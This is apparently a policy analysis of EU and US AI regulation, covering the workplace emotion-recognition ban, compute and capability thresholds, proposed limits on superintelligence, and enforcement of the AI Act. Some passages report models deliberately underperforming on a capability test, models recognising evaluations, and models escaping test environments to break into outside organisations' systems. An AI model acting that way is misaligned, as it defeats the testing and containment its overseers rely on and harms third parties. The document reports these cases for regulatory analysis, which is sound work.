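This would improve the rules for suppliers. A company that sells voice analysis of call-centre customers might have to discard the employee's side of each call by default, rather than just not marketing the product for use on staff. The provider of a general assistant would have to train it to refuse when a recording was clearly of a staff meeting.

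The rule for deployers would protect an employer whose assistant remarked, without being asked, that an employee sounded frustrated, because the employer had not sought the inference. But an employer could buy a transcription tool with a "mood" column and say that it only wanted the transcripts. An authority would then have to prove the employer's intent, perhaps by showing that managers sorted staff by that column. The drafter might do better to add the safeguards test for providers and leave the rule for employers as it is.

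Consent is one of two parts of the image ban that would not transfer well to the workplace. It makes an otherwise prohibited image lawful, but an employee may not be free to refuse an employer who has power over them, so consent could not replace the medical and safety exception.

A filter for intimate images can recognise nudity in the output, although it cannot detect whether the person shown consented. A filter for emotions would have to work out the setting from the rest of the conversation, because the word "frustrated" looks the same whether it describes a customer or an employee. It would make more mistakes, and many of them would block lawful uses. It would be easier to test, however, because actors could stage a meeting without exposing anyone to harm.

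### How the list can grow

Article 112(1) of the Act requires the Commission to consider once a year whether the prohibited practices in Article 5 and the high-risk uses in Annex III need changing, and to report its findings to Parliament and the Council. As under the 2021 proposal, the Commission cannot add prohibitions by itself, but it can add high-risk uses through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. In its February comments to the Council of the EU, France sought to restrain even this power by asking that the Commission take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states.

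If the Commission concludes in its yearly review that a practice should be banned, it has to propose an amending law, because only Parliament and the Council can add the practice to the list of prohibited practices.

Spain and members of Parliament instead attached the 2026 bans to the Omnibus, a bill already under negotiation for other reasons. Nine organisations criticised the Omnibus in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which introduces their joint paper, accepts that the harms are severe but specifically objects to legislators putting the bans into a supposedly technical simplification when the Act already had a review mechanism. Meanwhile, the EU continued to allow emotion recognition on migrants.

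The objection has some merit. A yearly review could compare several candidates on the same evidence, whereas amending a bill already in progress favours whichever practice has just caused a scandal. But a review can lead to a ban only if the Commission is willing to propose one, and in November 2025 it had not proposed this one. The Omnibus brought the ban into force about a year after the Grok episode.

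The same route can also shorten the list. Parliament and the Council could delete the emotion-recognition ban in a future simplification law.

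## Setting a capability threshold

The European Commission cannot add a practice to Article 5 of the AI Act by itself, but Article 51 lets it change the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP through a delegated act as the technology develops. Negotiators chose that figure in December 2023, and developers have since learned to build much more capable models with the same amount of computing.

Anyone who writes a rule with a capability threshold has to decide what to measure, where to set the threshold, and what a developer must do after crossing it.

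### What to measure

Most legislators have chosen training compute as the threshold measure. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider can check the estimate against the number of processors and how long they ran. But compute doesn't measure what a model can do, and two developers with the same processors may get very different results, depending on their data and methods.

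Tests are closer to what legislators care about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of assessment in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, with and without a model's help, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. But nobody can run the test until the model exists, and by then its developer may already be using it internally.

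Ordinary tests for models also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating, and a law with a threshold of 95% would never have applied to an honest developer.

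A third measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss on a sample of text is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers already track loss during training, so calculating perplexity takes little extra work.

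Some laws also depend on the size of the company. Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue test spares universities and small firms the paperwork, but it does not measure the model. A start-up with billions from investors and no sales could train a model as powerful as Google's. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed the state's law, questioned thresholds based on general features of the developer. It preferred training compute combined with other measures, and California's legislators combined compute with revenue.

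### Calculating training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. To process a token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

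Training a model of 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. A model of 30 billion parameters trained on the same data needs about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developer would have to train it on about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^25.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula overstates their compute unless it counts only those active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 30 billion for each token takes about as much compute as the smaller example.

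The formula also covers only the main stage of training, called pretraining. Developers then improve the model through reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to success. Both the EU and California count this later training towards the total. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model spent twice as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, the total would rise to about 1.1 × 10^26.

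### Where the lines are, and what follows

The EU has two compute thresholds. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models can skip some of the documentation.

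The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk, and the open-source relief no longer applies to it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain adequate cybersecurity, and evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.

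A provider can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on criteria such as test results and the number of business users.

California sets its threshold ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, all developers of such models must publish a transparency report, set up internal channels for whistleblowers, and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they involve death or serious injury.

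Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an accident that kills more than 50 people. LegiScan's *Bill Text* also requires the state to give these developers a way to submit confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amended act keeps a threshold of 10^26 operations, uses the same $500 million revenue test for large developers, and applies from 1 January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a US think tank, notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as another state that has enacted a frontier-model law, with a similar emphasis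 on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

The biggest developers also set their own thresholds. In their safety frameworks, they name dangerous capabilities in advance and describe the safeguards they will need once a model has them. One of the Forum's examples is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In its September 2026 system card, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one.

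| Rule | Line | 400 billion parameters (3.6 × 10^25 FLOP) | 30 billion parameters (2.7 × 10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP, as a guide | Above | Above |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Above | Below |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Below | Below |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Below | Below |
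| Companies' safety frameworks | A dangerous capability, shown by tests | Depends on the tests | Depends on the tests |

None of the state or EU thresholds in the table makes a model illegal. California mainly requires disclosure, while the EU also requires developers to reduce risks. Company frameworks can delay a release until safeguards are ready, but the company that wants to release the model usually decides whether they are ready. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but California has no such rule.

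GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53's first year, defends starting with disclosure. Legislating early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. That defence is reasonable if the harm arrives gradually, because incident reports can then prompt a stricter law in time, but it is weaker if the first serious incident could be a catastrophe.

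In November 2026, California's government recommended going further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These are still only recommendations, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work on them with the legislature starting in January.

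### How the EU's line was lobbied

Long before negotiators discussed a compute threshold, developers of general-purpose models argued that the law should regulate uses instead. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), an article in TIME, published a document that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in 2022. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. Under this approach, most of the AI Act's duties would fall on the companies that built or used an application.

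Parliament disagreed, and its June 2023 position required developers of foundation models, its term for models that others adapt to many tasks, to assess and reduce risks before release. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the reaction in *Byte by byte* (November 2023). It counted 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials had held that year: 84 with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Companies accounted for 66% of the meetings on AI that members of Parliament disclosed, up from 56% between 2019 and 2022.

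These figures show who had access to officials but not what the meetings changed. They also leave out meetings that nobody had to disclose. Better evidence of influence is that three governments nearly got the duties removed from the law when they resisted them in November 2023.

Negotiators had been moving towards a tiered system, with the heaviest duties for the most powerful models. On 10 November, according to the news outlet Euractiv, representatives of France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's officials ended a meeting early because there was nothing left to discuss. The three governments then circulated a joint paper, which Reuters reported on 18 November. It proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish basic information about each model and would face no penalties at first. The governments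 argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself.

Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were building models to compete with American ones, so France and Germany each had a company to protect. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised Mistral and held shares in it while publicly opposing strict rules. This makes a commercial motive plausible, but the governments could also have sincerely believed that costly rules would leave Europe dependent on American suppliers.

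The three governments lost on the main point, because the Act contains binding duties. But developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, and the heavier duties start at 10^25 FLOP, a level that few models had reached when negotiators agreed on it. Experts believed GPT-4 was one of them. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it.

California's law also became narrower on its way through the legislature. A California Assembly analysis lists changes that the bill's backers made "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish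 Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

The loss of the Attorney General's power may matter most. Starting in 2027, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Anyone who lobbied for a high threshold can therefore lobby again whenever someone proposes lowering it.

### How a compute line goes out of date

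In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

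SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so California does not count most of these Claude models as frontier models. A commenter on the post pointed out that the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may be above that threshold. Anthropic would then remain a frontier developer, but it would have to publish transparency reports only for those larger models. The EU's lower threshold may well cover the rest.

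The post's main concern is international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. This monitoring will miss a frontier model if a developer can build it with less computing than inspectors look for.

**Falling cost.** Anthropic's figures fit a longer trend. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering questions on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. These are the costs of running a model, however, and cheaper processors or lower profit margins can reduce them without any change in training.

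In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate has continued, a model as good as one that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would now, three years later, take about 4.4 × 10^23, or 23 times less. The 30-billion-parameter example uses six times that amount and is still well below the EU's threshold.

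A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported training two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model, one by reinforcement learning and the other on answers from its much larger R1 model. On a US mathematics competition, the first copy got 47% of the questions right and the second got 73%.

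Counting the compute used to generate the answers, as the EU does in some cases, barely raises the smaller model's total. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 100 billion tokens to train the 30-billion-parameter model. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and training the smaller model on them takes another 1.8 × 10^22. Its total rises from 2.7 × 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Most of the compute went into training the larger model, which the smaller model's total leaves out.

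Legal thresholds based on training compute don't cover the computing a model uses to answer a question. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that its o1 model solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics competition with one attempt at each. The figure rose to 83% when OpenAI sampled 64 answers per problem and took the most common one, and to 93% when it sampled 1,000 and used a program to rank them. The model's training compute was the same each time. A customer who runs hundreds of copies of a model together can therefore get better results from it than its developer measured, without moving it closer to a legal threshold.

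Test-based thresholds avoid these problems but give models an incentive to underperform, because a high score leads to restrictions. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave models an arithmetic test along with documents stating that developers would remove the models' arithmetic skills if they scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%.

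Models have since become much better at recognising tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves. This figure does not show that Mythos hid any capability, but it makes a low score harder to trust, because a model that suspects a test could deliberately fail it. Testers can partly compensate by first training the model on the task, which usually brings out hidden skills. A compute threshold avoids this problem because a model cannot reduce the amount of compute its developer has already used.

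### Moving the line, or using it only as a filter

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that legislators should update the threshold. Whether they should raise or lower it depends on their aim. If they want to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as those models grow. But it should fall if they want to cover every model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because developers need less computing each year to reach that level.

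The EU's definition supports the first aim because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, which keeps the number of regulated companies small. But a model could become exempt because competing models improved, even though it remained as dangerous as before. California's legislators anticipated this problem. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces a finding in which they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may later pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

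Legislators can lower a compute threshold only so far. At 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, the EU's heavier duties would apply to many university projects and small firms, most of whose models are harmless. Legislators could avoid this by lowering the threshold only for models with a particular ability. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI did this, with a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

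A more promising reply treats compute as a first filter. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute should identify which models deserve a closer look, while tests and other evidence should determine what their developers have to do. Compute suits the first job because it is easy to calculate and available early. If the filter flags a harmless model by mistake, the developer has to do some testing but doesn't take on a full set of duties.

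Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubted that compute would work even as a filter for selecting which models to test, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Her objection is strongest for models below the threshold. If the filter selects a harmless model, testing can correct the mistake, but it cannot reveal the dangers of a model that the filter leaves out.

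The EU's system already works partly as a filter that can be corrected in both directions, because providers can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models. Designation is the better answer to distillation and falling costs, if the Commission learns about the model in time. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation more specifically, by also covering any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. SB 53 has no equivalent of the Commission's designation power or New York's distillation provision.

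### Proposals to cap capability

Every legal threshold so far lets a developer continue once it has met its duties. In autumn 2026, politicians and AI companies proposed limits that developers could not exceed, either permanently or until they had better safeguards.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the broadest version, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

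A ban on superintelligence alone would be hard to apply in time, since officials might identify a superintelligent system only after someone had built it. Banning systems with precursor traits solves this by applying the ban earlier, but the earlier it applies, the more existing products it covers. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Supporters of a pause might accept that, but they would then need to defend the bill as a ban on much of the current industry.

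Some narrower proposals concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Casar has called a ban on it a priority for the next Congress, and California's recommendations include a power to cap it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement among the legislative principles of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, adds self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

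A capability threshold is hard to define. California's government describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model can design its successor "without human input". If a law used those words, a company could keep one employee to approve each step and argue that the limit did not apply. Vendors of crime-prediction software can use the word "solely" in the same way. Hashim and colleagues mention capping the share of a company's computing that goes to research and development, which is easier to measure. Such a cap would slow research whether people or AI systems did it, so it would also restrict harmless work.

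On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for developers to adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that companies would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models' behaviour well enough and had better tools for monitoring them. They would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims.

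OpenAI also published its own models' scores for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8. Perplexity as usually defined cannot be lower than 1, so these figures are presumably losses or use some other scale. According to Stanciuc, each drop in score came with new abilities, from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and then results on open mathematical problems. The measure is more informative than compute because it reflects better data and methods as well as bigger training runs. A model that reached 0.8 with a tenth of the usual compute would still be subject to the same limit.

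Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made the broader argument in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. This position is much stronger than the one OpenAI took on GPT-3 in 2022, because it treats capability as dangerous whatever people use it for.

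Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

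The first and third objections are connected. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company that reached the limit could stop pretraining, move its computing power to reinforcement learning, and keep making its model more capable while its loss stayed the same. DeepSeek's two 32-billion-parameter copies started from the same pretrained model and ended 26 percentage points apart, which shows how much later training can matter.

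Developers could game a limit based on loss, because loss depends on which text the testers use. A developer near the limit could leave out training data that resembled the test text, which would worsen the model's score without making it less useful for programming. Independent testers could use secret texts of many kinds, but developers would then have to give them access to the pretrained model, which companies rarely release.

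Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" leaves room to combine loss with tests of the finished model. A good test would detect capabilities added by reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not reflect. A model could deliberately fail the test, but it could not change the loss that its developer recorded during pretraining. Pachocki has not said where the first limit should be, when it should start, or how well developers must understand their models before they may cross it. That last requirement would determine whether the limit ever stopped anyone.

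## Enforcing each kind of rule

If developers adopted the limits that OpenAI proposes, they would check each other's safety claims. The EU leaves enforcement of the AI Act to public authorities, which received their powers in stages.

| Date | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Fines for breaching the prohibitions; duties for providers of general-purpose models |
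| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over general-purpose models; the Act's rules on market surveillance and complaints |
| 2 December 2026 | The two bans on sexual images |

For the first six months, an employer who scored staff for anger broke the law but risked no fine under it. Fines became possible in August 2025, but the rules for investigations by authorities and complaints from the public did not apply for another year. The Commission pointed out in its guidelines that people could meanwhile ask national courts to stop a prohibited practice, but few employees would want to sue their employer over a clause that no court had yet interpreted. When the Commission announced the August 2026 stage, it included the prohibitions among the rules whose enforcement was about to begin, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

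### Who enforces what

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only body that supervises general-purpose models. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union also gave it sole responsibility for two groups of AI systems. One covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except for some in areas such as critical infrastructure, policing, finance and the courts. The other covers systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, as the Digital Services Act defines them.

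National market surveillance authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers EU institutions. The AI Office is solely responsible for a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. National authorities therefore still supervise ordinary employers and schools, whatever software they use.

| Case | Who enforces |
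|---|---|
| A call centre scores its staff for anger | National authority |
| A vendor sells employers a "team engagement" dashboard built on another company's model | National authority |
| A manager asks a general assistant which colleagues seem disengaged | National authority for the employer; AI Office for the provider, if it also developed the model |
| Grok, as built into the platform X, produces nudes of real people | AI Office |
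| The developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP does not assess its risks | AI Office |
| An EU agency monitors its own staff's emotions | European Data Protection Supervisor |

In the third case, a single question typed by a manager can involve two authorities. The French authority could act against the employer in Lyon, but if it suspected that the assistant's provider had also broken the law, it would have to send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, but no fixed deadline for finishing the case.

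Once the AI Office does act against one of these systems, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They can also order a company to explain its system and to keep relevant data, which matters when the only trace of a breach is a chat history. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The office can also close a case without finding a breach if the company offers commitments and the office makes them binding.

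National enforcement started late. Governments had to name their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025, and the European Commission warns in *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* that it may take legal action against those that did not. By March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, as of 17 June nine countries had designated both authorities the Act requires, another 12 had designated one or had plans under way, and six had designated none.

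Employers in those six countries were subject to the same ban as employers elsewhere in the EU, but their employees had no AI authority to complain to. A capability threshold avoids this problem because a single office enforces it for the whole EU.

### The maximum fines

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a breach of the rules on general-purpose models, it is €15 million or 3%, again whichever is higher. Under the model rules, refusing a request for information is enough for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

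For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the limits are:

prohibited practice: 7% × €2 billion = €140 million

model rules: 3% × €2 billion = €60 million

For a company with a turnover of €200 million, the percentages give only €14 million and €6 million, so the fixed sums of €35 million and €15 million apply. Under both rules, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum when turnover is above €500 million.

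Small and medium-sized enterprises (broadly, companies with fewer than 250 staff and a turnover of up to €50 million) get the lower of the two figures for a prohibited practice. The Digital Omnibus extended this relief to "small mid-caps", the next size up, but only for lesser breaches. The article on fines for model providers doesn't include this relief, although the Commission must still keep each fine proportionate.

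| Company | Maximum for a prohibited practice | Maximum under the model rules |
|---|---|---|
| SME, turnover €10 million | €0.7 million | €15 million |
| Small mid-cap, turnover €100 million | €35 million | €15 million |
| Turnover €200 million | €35 million | €15 million |
| Turnover €2 billion | €140 million | €60 million |

The maximum fine rises abruptly when a company outgrows the SME definition. A vendor of emotion-recognition software with a turnover of €50 million faces a fine of at most €3.5 million as an SME, and up to €35 million once it no longer counts as one.

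A company that supplies both a model and a system built on it could face fines at both rates. For example, the AI Office could fine a developer up to 7% if its assistant lacked adequate safeguards against fake nudes of real people, and up to 3% for failing to assess the risks of the underlying model.

A private school that uses software to monitor its pupils' emotions could be fined millions, but a state school may face no fine, because the Act lets each country decide how far authorities may fine public bodies. Where a country exempts them, the main sanction against a state school is an order to stop using the software.

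### Article 5 cases, and the Budapest Bank precedent

The Future of Privacy Forum noted a lack of announced enforcement in early 2026, but this is weak evidence about whether employers were complying, because the rules on market surveillance did not apply for another six months. Some national authorities have probably started work since then. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that governments compared their experiences of market surveillance and prohibited practices at an AI Board meeting on 18 November 2026.

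The nearest precedent on emotion recognition comes from data protection law. Budapest Bank in Hungary used AI to look for signs of emotion in the voices on its recorded customer-service calls. The bank used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back and to check the quality of its employees' work.

In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that the bank had breached several of the GDPR's main principles and obligations. It ordered the bank to change its practices and stop analysing emotions in the recordings. It also fined the bank 250 million forints, then about €700,000, which is 2% of the €35 million that a large company can now be fined for a prohibited practice.

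Under the GDPR, a company can sometimes process personal data without consent if its legitimate interests outweigh those of the people concerned. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority required that employees' interests be weighed separately from customers' because employees' subordinate position makes them vulnerable. The authority also cited the EU data protection regulators' joint opinion of 2021.

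The GDPR order protected callers as well as staff, whereas the AI Act's ban in Article 5 would have let the bank keep analysing its customers. The order also didn't depend on whether the voice data counted as biometric, so the same reasoning could extend to a transcript.

The drawback of the GDPR is that it requires authorities to weigh interests case by case. A bank with a better privacy notice and a more careful assessment might have persuaded the authority to let it continue. Under the AI Act, an employer without a medical or safety reason cannot justify using the practice on employees, however strong its interests are.

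People can also rely on the GDPR where a government has been slow to appoint an AI authority. Every member state has had a data protection authority for years, and employees can complain to it if their employer analyses their voices.

### How a breach comes to light

Emotion recognition at work is hard to notice. A call centre already records its calls, so adding software that scores the voices for emotion changes nothing an employee can see or hear. An employee might learn of it from a strange remark in an appraisal, or by using the GDPR right to request a copy of the personal data an employer holds, but only if they suspect something.

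Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority, so a trade union could complain on behalf of a worker who fears dismissal without naming them. Works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in many European companies, may learn of a system before it is used. In Germany, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. But many small companies have no works council, and pupils have no equivalent body. Journalists revealed some of the best-known school cases, as when ProPublica tested an aggression detector.

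An employer who relies on the medical or safety exception leaves more evidence than one who knowingly breaks the ban and has an obvious motive to say nothing. Employers using the exception still have to inform the people exposed to the system, so staff should at least learn that it is running and can question the reason for it.

Vendors are easier to find than their customers because they advertise. An authority that saw a company offering to score employees' morale could demand its records and identify many of the employers using it at once. That doesn't help find a manager who asks a general assistant about employees' morale, since no vendor has advertised that use.

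The ban on fake nudes is easier to check from outside. Anyone can open a public image generator and test its safeguards, as Mantzarlis did with ten nudify sites, and victims may come across the images. Nobody outside a company can run a similar test on the software it uses on its own recordings.

A capability threshold reduces the search to a few companies, which have to notify the Commission themselves.

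The difficulty is checking what those companies report. In November 2026, the think tank The Future Society and others warned EU leaders in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results. Claims about compute are easier to check than claims that a model has no dangerous abilities, which require access to the model and people who know how to test it.

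The chance of detection affects how much a fine deters. Suppose that authorities discovered 1% of prohibited practices and 50% of breaches of the model rules. If they always imposed the maximum on the company with a €2 billion turnover, its expected fines would be:

prohibited practice: 1% × €140 million = €1.4 million

model rules: 50% × €60 million = €30 million

This example uses invented percentages but the real ratio between the two maximum fines. For the fines to deter this company equally, authorities would have to detect prohibited practices at least three-sevenths (60/140) as often as breaches of the model rules. They are unlikely to manage that, because they have thousands of employers to watch but only a few developers. Publicity may deter employers more than the fines do, because a company could have trouble recruiting if its staff discovered it was monitoring their feelings.

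### The first test of the model rules

The AI Office has few staff for enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the office's powers over them took effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* estimate of about 40 people in the AI safety unit. Either figure is roughly one person for each of the 30-odd models that Epoch AI had counted above the threshold by June 2025. The Digital Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

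The first cases arose before the enforcement powers were in place. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The public learned much of this from the companies, which is some evidence that developers report serious incidents. But the victims were other organisations that might have gone public themselves, so the disclosures don't show that a developer would report an incident nobody outside the company had noticed.

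Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. By late November the Commission had asked for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

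On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said only that it was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had therefore moved from voluntary documents to being close to formal proceedings. That is fairly quick for a new office with a small staff, though it helped that the Commission knew which two companies to ask.

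The Act may not apply to the incidents at all. Both happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research before release puts them outside the AI Office's authority.

Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 of the Act supports this view because it requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the exemption covered everything a developer did before release. The companies could reply that a developer becomes a provider only when it places a model on the market, so the duty applies to further work on models already on sale. The case may therefore depend on which models escaped and whether customers could already use them.

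The exemption also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data and check that the system complies with the law. An accidental escape, in which an agent leaves the laboratory and breaks into another company's servers, does not fit that definition well.

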